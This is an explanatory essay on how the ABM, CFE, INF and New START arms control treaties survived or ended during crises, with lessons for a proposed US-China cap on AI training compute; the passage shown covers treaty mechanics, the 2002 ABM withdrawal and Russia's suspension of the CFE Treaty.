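# How arms control treaties fare in crises, from the ABM withdrawal to the New START suspension, and what this suggests for AI compute caps

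## Limitation treaties, crises and compute caps: the basics

In an arms control treaty, states restrict their own weapons in return for the same restraint from others. A limitation treaty caps the number or type of weapons, or other capabilities, that its parties may have. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Three other limits on major weapons had already gone: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, on missile defences; the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, on medium-range ground-launched missiles; and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), on tanks, artillery and aircraft.

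All four treaties ended during years of war or sharp confrontation. Their record is therefore relevant to whether the United States and China would keep to a more recently proposed international limit, on the computing power used for artificial intelligence, during a crisis over Taiwan or anywhere else.

### The four working parts of a treaty

Suppose two rival states, Alder and Birch, each have 150 launchers for long-range missiles, and each fears the other will build more. They sign a treaty whose central limit is 100 launchers each. The treaty also needs a counting rule to define which launchers count toward that limit. Otherwise Birch could take 50 launchers out of service, store them and declare itself compliant.

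New START, whose text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), had three central limits: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the third limit was meant to prevent breakout, a quick move past the limits before the other side could respond. Some counting rules are deliberately inaccurate. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although the United States has an estimated 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers.

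The second part is a way to check compliance. Alder sends Birch a list of its bases with the number of launchers at each, and Birch compares the list with satellite pictures. A few times a year, Birch's inspectors also choose a base and count the launchers there. Satellites and other remote sensors are called national technical means, because each state runs its own and needs no permission to enter another country. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (1972)* relied on them alone, and each party promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them. That was workable for large radars and fixed launch sites. But satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, so New START added a shared database, notices of every change in it, and on-site inspections at missile, submarine and air bases.

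A treaty's inspections can end before its limits do. The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered indefinitely but gave each side only 13 years of routine inspections, with 20 a year at first, then 15, then ten (treaty text, Reagan Library, 1987). The inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group. The ban continued for another 18 years.

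The parties will eventually disagree about what they have seen. Birch's satellites photograph a long new building at one of Alder's bases. Birch suspects it holds launchers, and Alder says it holds trucks. They can try to settle this in the consultative commission, a standing body of delegates from both sides, where Alder can offer to open the building. Such bodies have little power. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the ABM Treaty's commission could not impose sanctions on a violator, though it kept the two superpowers in contact when other diplomacy broke down. The equivalent group under the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990)* decided by consensus, so a state under suspicion could block a finding against itself by objecting.

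The last part is the exit clause, which lets Alder and Birch each leave if they give six months' warning and explain why. In real treaties this is usually a supreme-interests clause, and all four treaties had one in nearly identical words. Under such a clause, a party may leave once it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty regulates have put its most vital interests at risk. The party must tell the others what those events are, but it alone decides whether to leave. The notice period, the time between announcing withdrawal and being free of the treaty, was six months for the ABM and INF treaties, 150 days for the CFE Treaty and three months for New START. New START also had a fixed term of ten years, which could be extended by up to five.

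These exit clauses deal with a party that wants to leave and have little to do with ending a treaty that has served its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole arrangement. Without an exit clause, a state in a crisis would have to rely on general treaty law, which makes leaving difficult. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave because of an unforeseen change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations.

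Withdrawal means leaving a treaty for good under its exit clause, while suspension means that a state stops carrying out some or all of its duties but formally remains a party. None of the four exit clauses mentions suspension, but Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and New START in 2023. Messmer (2026) recounts both cases in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House.

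### The four treaties

The ABM Treaty lasted almost thirty years, until the United States left in June 2002, according to NTI, a US non-profit concerned with nuclear threats. New START lasted fifteen, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The CFE Treaty was the only one of the four with more than two parties. Twenty-two states signed it, and the number of parties rose to 30 after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up. Its main ceilings applied to two blocs, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and RFE/RL's *Conventional Forces In Europe* gives the figure for each.

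| Treaty | Parties | What it limited | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites each, cut to one by a 1974 protocol, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors per site | 1972–2002 |
| CFE | 22 states in two blocs, later 30 states | Between the Atlantic and the Urals, for each bloc: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft, 2,000 attack helicopters | 1992–2023 (year of Russia's withdrawal) |
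| INF | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: none allowed | 1988–2019 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers; 1,550 warheads on them; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 2011–2026 |

### Cause and occasion

An outside crisis is a war, attack or confrontation over something the treaty doesn't cover. Suppose Alder and Birch have a treaty limiting launchers. A disagreement between them over the number of launchers is a treaty dispute. If Birch goes to war with its neighbour Cedar over land and Alder arms Cedar, the war is an outside crisis, even though Alder and Birch are on opposite sides of both conflicts.

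Suppose Birch now leaves the treaty. The war caused the exit if Birch would otherwise have stayed, but if Birch already meant to leave, the war only gave it a convenient moment and a public reason. Many real cases probably lie in between, where a government was already half inclined to leave and a crisis brought the decision forward by some years. These cases are hard to tell apart because nobody can rerun events without the crisis, and governments tend to keep their weapons plans secret for a long time.

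The exit clause makes the evidence harder to interpret. A withdrawing party has to cite extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. A government that leaves because of a territorial war therefore has a reason to describe the war as a missile issue, and one that leaves to pursue a weapon it has wanted for ten years has a reason to cite a sudden event.

Analysts disagree about why Russia suspended New START. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the suspension primarily to US support for Ukraine, which Moscow wanted Washington to end before it would resume its duties. Messmer writes that Russia no longer wanted US inspectors to visit its facilities. Both may be right, since a state at war has more to hide from its enemy's allies and suppliers, but the two explanations suggest different lessons. If US support for Ukraine was the main reason, a settlement there might have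 revived the treaty. Under Messmer's explanation, the problem was the inspections themselves. Messmer also writes that some strategists had come to see the ABM and INF treaties as overly constraining, and a crisis can hide this kind of earlier motive.

For decades Washington and Moscow tried to keep their other disputes out of nuclear arms control, a practice called compartmentalisation. The opposite approach, linkage, makes action on a treaty depend on the outcome of a different dispute. The Federation of American Scientists judges that compartmentalisation was never complete but largely worked during the Cold War and just after it, and that Russia now rejects it openly. Where linkage is stated policy, an outside crisis can affect a treaty even if neither side has a complaint about the treaty itself.

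Five questions help to separate cause from occasion, and they apply in the same form to every case.

1. What had the leaving party planned before the crisis? Budgets, weapon tests and earlier official statements can show whether it already wanted to be free of the limit.
2. What reason did it give? A stated reason is weak evidence of motive by itself, but it becomes useful next to the earlier plans.
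3. Which parts of the treaty stopped, and in what order? Inspections, data exchanges, commission meetings and the central limits can all lapse at different times.
4. What happened to the capped numbers? A state can leave a treaty and stay below its old ceiling, or remain a party and go over it.
5. What replaced the treaty? If the same governments soon agree on new limits, the objection was probably to the old terms. If nothing follows, the objection may have been to limits as such, or the relationship may have become too bad for any agreement.

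If Birch had begun building a launcher factory two years before the war, and had 140 launchers a year after leaving the treaty, the war looks like an occasion for leaving. If Birch had no such plans, shut out inspectors when Alder's arms reached Cedar, stayed at 100 launchers and offered to readmit the inspectors once the shipments stopped, the war looks like a cause. Even then, the launcher count is ambiguous evidence, because Birch may have stayed at 100 only because it lacked the money to build more.

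### What a compute cap is

A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the computing power used to train AI models, or on the computing hardware that parties may run unmonitored. During training, computers process huge quantities of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute and is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps such as one multiplication. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a cap usually sets a threshold, in total FLOP or FLOP per second, above which a violation becomes possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that recent advances in AI have come mainly from more compute. It would prefer to limit what models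 can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so it treats compute as a proxy. Compute also depends on hardware that inspectors can count. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

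A compute cap would slow AI development but not stop it, because better training data and algorithms would still improve models, as Finke notes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* adds that dangerous training runs will probably need less and less compute, so a fixed cap would become less restrictive over time. Some domestic rules, including the European Union's AI Act, already use compute thresholds, but no international cap exists as of December 2026. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Since then, US-China diplomacy has dealt with other issues. After a September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in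 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent mentioned no cap on compute. In the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. These controls limit compute, but the United States imposes them unilaterally, so they are not an agreement that China could suspend or withdraw from.

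## Withdrawal by notice: the ABM Treaty, 2001–2002

The United States left the ABM Treaty by the procedure the treaty provided. It gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. President George W. Bush cited the attacks of 11 September when he announced the withdrawal, but he had talked about leaving the treaty since his election campaign, so it is unclear how much the attacks influenced the decision.

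### The clause and the notice

Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* gave the treaty unlimited duration but let either party withdraw under the usual supreme-interests clause, with six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events. Short of withdrawal, either party could propose amendments, the two had to review the treaty together every five years, and the consultative commission could discuss changes in the strategic situation.

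The State Department sent its notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces the text. The United States first observed that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It then listed the extraordinary events it was citing as grounds for withdrawal: since 1972, various states and non-state groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, some had recently shown that they would use them against the United States, and several states were developing long-range missiles. It concluded that it had to build missile defences for its own territory, its forces abroad and its allies. The treaty barred both countries from building a defence of their whole territory or placing anti-missile systems abroad.

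Most of these "events" were part of a trend that had lasted almost thirty years. The notice did not identify the recent demonstration it mentioned, but neither the September hijackings nor the anthrax letters sent to American newsrooms and senators that autumn involved missiles. Senator Joseph Biden raised a similar doubt the day before the announcement, according to Wade Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*. Biden did not think the threats met the supreme-interests test, but he also doubted that winning the legal argument would stop the president.

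Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, also acknowledged that each party had the right to leave the treaty. He said the move had not surprised Russia, but he called it a mistake.

The treaty remained binding until 13 June 2002, when all of it ended at once, including the limits, the commission and the promise not to hide things from the other side's satellites. Bush said the task was now to develop and deploy defences against limited missile attacks, and he asked Congress to approve his full budget request.

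### What Bush wanted before the attacks

Bush had described this sequence as a candidate. In a speech excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Candidates on Defense* (2000), he promised to deploy missile defences at the earliest possible date and to offer Russia the treaty amendments this required. If Russia refused, he would "give prompt notice" under the treaty. In a May 2000 statement, *New leadership on national security*, Bush added that any amended treaty had to allow whatever technologies and experiments an adequate defence needed. He told reporters that he wanted to know whether a system in space could work. Article V of the treaty banned developing and testing space-based, sea-based, air-based and mobile land-based systems.

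As president, Bush kept the aim but for a time stopped mentioning withdrawal. In his speech of 1 May, *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Bush (2001) said that the United States had to "move beyond the constraints" of the treaty and invited Russia to help replace it with a new framework. He also promised allies real consultations. In *Missile Defense Plan Short on Substance*, Daalder and Lindsay (2001) found most of the speech vague but thought Bush had made it perfectly clear that the treaty was dead.

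| Statement | The threat he named | What he wanted done with the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Rogue states, terrorist groups and others seeking weapons of mass destruction; accidental launches | Amend it, or give notice if Russia refused |
| 1 May 2001 | Small numbers of missiles in the hands of hostile states, with Iraq as the example | Replace it, together with Russia |
| 13 December 2001 | Terrorists who strike without warning, and rogue states | Leave it in six months |

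Terrorist groups were already on the list in May 2000, and after the attacks Bush put them first. In Shanghai on 21 October, Bush (2001) said that the attacks made it "clearer than ever" that the treaty was outdated, which suggests he already held that view.

The attacks fit poorly with the case for missile defence. Senator Carl Levin, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, explained why that autumn in the Arms Control Association's *A Debate Deferred*. US intelligence agencies had judged that an enemy was much more likely to deliver a weapon of mass destruction by truck, ship or small plane than by missile. These methods were cheaper and more accurate, and unlike a missile they did not reveal who had sent the weapon. Levin thought that after the attacks nobody could call rogue states' missiles the most urgent threat, as Bush had in May.

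The administration's budget and building plans also predate the attacks. It had asked for $8.3 billion for missile defence in the 2002 fiscal year, 57 per cent more than the year before. In July 2001 it told Russia and US allies that its testing would conflict with the treaty within months. It planned to start building missile silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, in April 2002, according to Boese's *Democrats Withdraw Missile Defense Restrictions*. The treaty barred the United States from putting interceptors there unless Russia agreed to treat the site as a test range. To leave the treaty by April, the administration would have had to give notice in October 2001, but it did not do so until December. On 10 September, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote in answer to a question from Levin that there were no plans to violate the treaty in 2002. Levin noticed that this left open whether the administration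 planned to withdraw from it.

### What the attacks changed

The clearest effect was in Congress. Democrats had gained control of the Senate in the spring of 2001, when Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican party. On 7 September Levin's committee voted 13 to 12 for a defence bill that moved $1.3 billion of the missile defence request to other programmes. The bill also barred spending on anything inconsistent with the ABM Treaty unless the president certified that the spending was in the national interest and Congress then voted to fund it. Levin said this restriction would have applied even after a withdrawal. Bush threatened to veto the bill.

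Eight days after the attacks, Levin took the restriction out and put it in a separate bill for later debate. On 21 September the Senate restored the money, though it let the president spend it on counter-terrorism instead. In the House, two Democrats had planned to cut $918 million, mostly from the Fort Greely work, but settled for a transfer of $400 million that left Fort Greely alone. A House aide told Boese that the main reason was that nobody wanted to oppose the president.

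It is hard to say how much the restriction would have hindered Bush had it become law. It had passed committee by one vote and still faced a floor fight and a veto. It could not have stopped him from giving notice of withdrawal. At most, it would have made him ask Congress to approve each prohibited test, which might have been enough to slow the programme.

The attacks also changed relations with Russia, and informed observers wrongly expected this to help preserve the treaty. Before the November summit between Bush and Putin, Levin wrote that withdrawal had once seemed inevitable but now looked less likely, because Washington needed Russia in its coalition against terrorism. He hoped for a modified treaty. Senator Jack Reed warned the administration on similar grounds that leaving would be counterproductive.

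Documents released in December 2025 show that Bush did not see it that way. On 8 November 2001 Putin telephoned him to prepare for the summit, a fifteen-minute call recorded in the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2001). According to Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026), Bush said the United States could either test missile defences without restriction, beyond what the treaty allowed, and share information with Moscow, or, if Russia objected, he would have to withdraw. Putin said he would think it over. Bush had described a similar choice as a candidate, but he now asked Russia to accept unrestricted testing and did not mention amendments.

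Putin told the *Financial Times* on the day of the announcement that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only ways to leave it jointly. Rumsfeld partly confirmed this. According to Boese, he said the two sides had spent most of the year looking for a way to withdraw together. The November call shows that Bush had also offered an alternative, though a treaty that no longer restricted American testing would not have limited much.

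The new partnership did soften Russia's response. Putin told Russians that the decision did not threaten them, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal* (2001) interpreted his restraint as an effort to protect the rapprochement that began when Moscow joined the campaign against terrorism. Some in Moscow were angrier. Aleksei Arbatov, a pro-Western member of parliament, said in The Nation's *Mission Unilateralism* that Russia had held out its hand after 11 September and the United States had spat into it.

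The war discouraged criticism at home and among allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2002) argued that the reaction would have been more severe if American troops had not been in combat, and that Bush used the moment to advance an existing agenda. Two weeks before the announcement, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for preserving the treaty. Yet NATO defence ministers raised no objection when they met in December, according to a senior Pentagon official. A European diplomat told Boese that this reflected resignation rather than agreement.

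Bush would very probably have withdrawn from the treaty even without the September 11 attacks. He had promised to, the treaty prohibited the tests and silos he wanted, and Russia had not accepted his terms. The attacks made withdrawal easier, since Congress had shelved its restrictions and few governments wanted to quarrel with the United States. They may have brought the date forward a little, or delayed it while Bush sought Putin's help in Afghanistan, but the evidence is not good enough to tell.

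### START II and the Moscow Treaty

START II was the first treaty lost to the withdrawal. Signed by the two countries in 1993, it would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Strategists regard these missiles as dangerous in a crisis because an attacker can destroy several warheads with one or two of its own, which gives each side a reason to fire first. START II had still not entered into force in 2001. Russia's parliament had approved it in April 2000, but the ratification law entitled Russia to leave if the US withdrew from the ABM Treaty, according to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000).

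Washington therefore knew twenty months before it gave notice that withdrawal could mean losing START II. On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The loss mattered because Russia could now keep its multiple-warhead missiles and build new ones. But START II had still not taken effect nine years after it was signed, and it might never have done so.

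Three weeks earlier, on 24 May, Bush and Putin had signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, known as SORT or the Moscow Treaty. Each side agreed to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, a range Bush had already pledged unilaterally in November 2001. SORT had no detailed counting rules. It also had no inspections or data exchange, so the parties relied on those of START I, an older treaty that expired in 2009. SORT was set to expire on the day its limit took effect, and either party could leave on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events.

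This suited Bush, who had said in May 2000 that such cuts should not need years of detailed negotiation. It suited Putin less. Strobe Talbott, deputy secretary of state under President Bill Clinton, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business* that in June 2000 Putin had turned down Clinton's offer of a deal covering both missile defence and nuclear cuts, hoping to do better with the next president. Putin ended up with no ABM Treaty and a reductions treaty that let the United States store the warheads it removed from its missiles.

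SORT had few provisions, but warhead numbers did fall, and the United States reached the agreed range in 2009. Nothing replaced the limits on missile defence. Bush had talked in May 2001 about a new framework that might one day include a joint defence with Russia, but the two governments never agreed on one.

### Interceptors and the limit of 100

Since 1974 the treaty had allowed each side one site with at most 100 interceptors. The United States had none in service when it withdrew, because it had closed its only site, in North Dakota, in the 1970s. By the end of 2017 it had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed, with 40 at Fort Greely and four in California.

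The comparison is misleading in one respect, because Bush objected to the treaty's limits on where interceptors could go and what they could defend, not to the limit on their number. The treaty confined the American site to a missile field or, after a one-time exchange, to Washington. It also forbade any defence of the whole country, so even ten interceptors in Alaska would have broken it.

Missile defences also became harder to count after the withdrawal. The White House (2003) dropped the distinction between national defences and "theater" defences, which protect forces and allies in a region, and called it largely a product of the treaty. In November 2020 the US Navy used a ship-launched interceptor, designed for regional defence, to destroy a target simulating an intercontinental missile. Under Article II, all missiles of a type tested this way would have counted as anti-ballistic missile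 interceptors, and Article V would have banned them at sea. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield that is to include interceptors in space.

### Russia's new weapons

In March 2018 Putin told Russia's parliament about a set of new strategic weapons, including a fast, manoeuvrable glide vehicle called Avangard, a heavy missile called Sarmat, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. He said Russia had developed them in response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the missile defences that followed.

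The designs fit this explanation. An ordinary warhead follows a predictable arc through space, where American interceptors are meant to hit it. A glide vehicle flies lower and changes course, and an underwater drone avoids the interceptors. A country that expected no missile defences would have little use for such expensive alternatives. Putin was also uneasy about the defences well before 2018. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that sued for transcripts of the two presidents' conversations, quotes Bush telling Putin in 2007 that he had not realised how harshly Russia would react to the missile defence system.

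Other evidence suggests that the withdrawal was not the cause. In the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was in force, Soviet engineers began work on the glide vehicle that became Avangard, in response to President Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans. Sarmat replaces an ageing Soviet missile that Russia would have had to retire anyway. And if the United States fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, a common planning assumption, its 44 interceptors could engage only eleven of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed Russia.

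Putin said in 2001 that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia. He may have been protecting a useful partnership, or feared what the American system could become once no treaty restrained it. Missile defence probably influenced which weapons Russia chose. It is much harder to believe that Russia would have gone without them if the United States had stayed in the treaty, given when work on Avangard began.

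### How much harm the exit did

Defenders of the withdrawal can point out that it was lawful and that the worst predictions did not come true. The United States used a right that both parties had written into the treaty, gave the full notice and kept Russia informed. Putin reportedly learned of the announcement six days in advance. During 2001 Russian officials had warned that a unilateral exit could undo more than 30 other agreements, but by the end of the year Russia had left none of them, and START II was the only one it dropped when the ABM Treaty ended. Relations in 2002 were good enough for SORT and for a new council between Russia and NATO. The number of deployed warheads kept falling. In 2010 the two countries signed New START, which had lower limits than SORT and included inspections. This suggests that the 2002 exit had not wrecked arms control between them.

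Critics, including Messmer, date the decline of US-Russian nuclear arms control to Bush's decision to withdraw. One argument is that the exit set a precedent. Sergei Ivanov, Russia's defence minister, asked in December 2001 why other countries should abide by agreements if one country did not, and the United States later used a nearly identical clause to leave the INF Treaty. Levin had also warned of Russia keeping its multiple-warhead missiles and China speeding up its own programme in response. Russia did keep its missiles, but China's rapid expansion came much later, with its arsenal roughly doubling between 2020 and 2025, so the 2002 exit is a doubtful cause.

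The best-documented harm from the withdrawal was a dispute over missile defences in Europe. Article IX had barred both countries from deploying anti-missile systems outside their own territory. After the withdrawal, the Bush administration planned interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. At their last meeting, in 2008, Putin explained Russia's objections at length and Bush would not change his position, according to the National Security Archive. The dispute continued under their successors, and when Russia signed New START in 2010, it declared that it might withdraw if American missile defences grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces.

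That dispute could hardly have taken the same form under the ABM Treaty, so the withdrawal did lasting damage that was not apparent from Putin's mild response in 2001. But the withdrawal was only one of his grievances. The transcripts also show him objecting to the Iraq war and to NATO membership for Ukraine and Georgia, which were unrelated to the treaty.

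## Linkage to a territorial dispute: the CFE Treaty, 1999–2023

The CFE Treaty ended much more slowly than the ABM Treaty. Russia stopped observing it in December 2007 but formally left only in November 2023. The suspension arose from a dispute over an updated version of the treaty, which the NATO states had signed in 1999 but refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

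### What the treaty capped

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the original treaty in 1990 so that neither alliance could launch a surprise attack in Europe. Such an attack needs heavy equipment, so the treaty capped five kinds of it between the Atlantic and the Urals, from tanks (20,000 for each bloc) to attack helicopters (2,000). No single country could hold more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total. The treaty also set lower ceilings for zones within this area, to stop either side massing ground equipment in central Europe.

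The ceilings were equal, so the Warsaw Pact, which had far more equipment, had to make most of the cuts. Countries had 40 months to destroy their surplus or, in some cases, convert it to civilian use, and other parties could send inspectors to watch. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*, the parties disposed of more than 52,000 items between 1992 and 2008 and carried out some 6,000 inspections. NATO puts the number of items destroyed at more than 60,000, according to World Politics Review's *After Russia’s Exit, Time for West to Close the Book on CFE*.

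The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* took effect. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and eight successor states divided up its quota. But the treaty listed the members of each group by name, and a country that joined the other alliance did not automatically change groups. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted towards the old Warsaw Pact ceiling. The parties had anticipated this problem and agreed in December 1996 to start negotiating an adapted treaty the next month, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ACDA Fact Sheet on CFE Treaty* (1996).

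### Chechnya and the flank limits

By then the parties had already amended the treaty once because of the war in Chechnya. To keep either alliance from outflanking the other, the original text allowed each bloc only 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units on Europe's northern and southern flanks combined. The southern flank included Russia's North Caucasus military district, where Chechnya lies. Russia sent its army into Chechnya in December 1994 and was still fighting there when the 40-month deadline for meeting the treaty's limits passed.

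Russia also thought the flank limits were unfair because it and Ukraine were the only countries with limits on where they could put equipment within their own territory. But the war made the problem urgent. A short online history, *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, gives unrest in Chechnya and other Russian regions as the reason Moscow kept asking for changes.

In May 1996 the parties agreed on a compromise known as the Flank Document. The original limits would apply to a smaller part of Russia, and Russia could keep more equipment in the original flank area. Russia's overall ceilings stayed the same.

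This crisis was easier to accommodate than the later ones for three reasons. Russia was fighting on its own territory, so no other party had lost land or was hosting unwelcome troops. The dispute was about where weapons could be located, which the treaty itself regulated, so negotiators could settle it by redrawing a map. And the other parties could give way without allowing Russia any more tanks overall.

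Russia exceeded even the compromise's new flank limits, though it stayed within its overall ceilings and said the excess was temporary. The other parties complained but did not leave. In 2002 Russia declared that it had come down to the agreed levels, and NATO accepted this. The treaty had survived a war and several years of open non-compliance with one of its lesser limits.

### The bargain at Istanbul

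The parties signed the adapted treaty in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. It replaced the bloc limits with a ceiling for each country's own equipment and another for all the equipment on its territory, including that of foreign forces. A country could station forces on another's territory only with that country's advance consent. New members could also join, which the original treaty did not allow.

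Russia made a set of promises at the same meeting. They appear in two documents of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which all the parties belong: the *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999) and the summit declaration.

- In Georgia, Russia would cut its equipment to at most 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces by the end of 2000. It would close its bases at Vaziani and Gudauta by 1 July 2001 and negotiate over two others.
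- In Moldova, it would remove or destroy its treaty-limited equipment by the end of 2001 and withdraw all its forces by the end of 2002.

All the parties undertook to move "expeditiously" towards ratification. These promises were political and not legally binding. The Final Act records the undertakings on ratification and Russia's withdrawal a few paragraphs apart, but no sentence in it makes ratification conditional on the withdrawal.

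The NATO states nevertheless treated the withdrawal as a condition. In 2002 they accepted that Russia had met the weapons limits but said it still had to keep its promises on Georgia and Moldova. Russia had kept those promises only in part. It had not closed Gudauta on time, and the Parliament of Georgia (2001) protested within weeks of the deadline. By 2006 Russian equipment was leaving Georgia, but Russian troops were still in Moldova.

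Russia was also using linkage. It wanted a political settlement in Transnistria, a region of eastern Moldova that had broken away in the early 1990s, before it withdrew its troops from there. The Moldovan delegation objected that this amounted to rewriting the Istanbul commitments, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Repudiates Istanbul Commitments in JCG Meetings*. Ratification of a treaty limiting tanks across Europe now depended on Russia's withdrawal, which in turn depended on the status of Transnistria.

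The adapted treaty's rules made the deadlock worse. It could take effect only when all 30 parties had ratified it, including Georgia and Moldova. Even if every NATO state had ratified, either Georgia or Moldova could have held the treaty up until the Russian troops left, and both had good reason to. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, and Ukraine never completed the formalities.

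Linkage can work if the other side wants the treaty more than what it must give up. Russia wanted the adapted treaty because it would have ended the bloc limits and allowed limits on Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which joined NATO in 2004 and had no ceilings. But Russia evidently cared more about keeping its influence in Moldova and Georgia, so the pressure failed. Meanwhile the original treaty, which the pressure was not meant to harm, became more outdated every year. A cap on AI computing power could be vulnerable in the same way if one party made it depend on a settlement over Taiwan.

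### From suspension to withdrawal

In June 2007 Russia called an extraordinary conference in Vienna and presented its complaints. NATO responded with elements for a joint final document (NATO, 2007), but the two sides did not agree. On 13 July President Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty. The suspension took effect on 12 December, and the treaty then lost its functions one at a time.

| Date | Who acted | What they stopped doing | What continued |
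|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Russia | Exchanging data, accepting inspections, observing the limits | Attendance at the consultative group |
| November 2011 | United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Moldova | Giving Russia data and notices, accepting its inspectors | The limits, and all duties to other parties |
| March 2015 | Russia | Attending the consultative group | Formal membership |
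| November 2023 | Russia | Formal membership | Nothing |
| From November 2023 | NATO states, then others | All duties, towards every party | Formal membership |

The Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) said it had no plans for a massive build-up and set out Russia's terms for returning to the treaty. It wanted compensation for the forces NATO had gained by enlarging, restraint in stationing troops abroad, an end to flank limits on Russian territory, limits on the four new NATO members that were outside the treaty, and entry into force of the adapted treaty without "artificial conditions".

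In the autumn of 2007 the United States had offered to loosen the linkage. Under this plan, which NATO called the "parallel actions" package, the allies would move towards ratification while Russia took agreed steps in Georgia and Moldova, so neither side had to go first. The allies would also consider changing the ceilings once the adapted treaty was in force. Russia replied that it was being asked for concrete steps in return for promises to "consider" its concerns later, according to a statement the Acronym Institute published.

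Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, while the package was still under discussion. Russia then recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states and kept troops in both. Gudauta, the base it had promised to close, is in Abkhazia. The dispute shifted from when Russian troops would leave Georgia to whether the regions they occupied were part of Georgia. Moscow could claim that the Abkhaz authorities consented to its troops, but the NATO states did not recognise those authorities as a government.

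The Obama administration tried again in 2010 with a framework for new talks. These stalled in 2011 because Russia would not accept the principle of host-country consent or resume its duties under the original treaty. That November the United States stopped sharing data with Russia, and Britain did the same "in the hope that it will encourage" Russia to return. Russia did not return, and in March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea, it left the consultative group. Merlen, in *Russia’s suspension of the CFE Treaty*, described this as all but formally pulling out.

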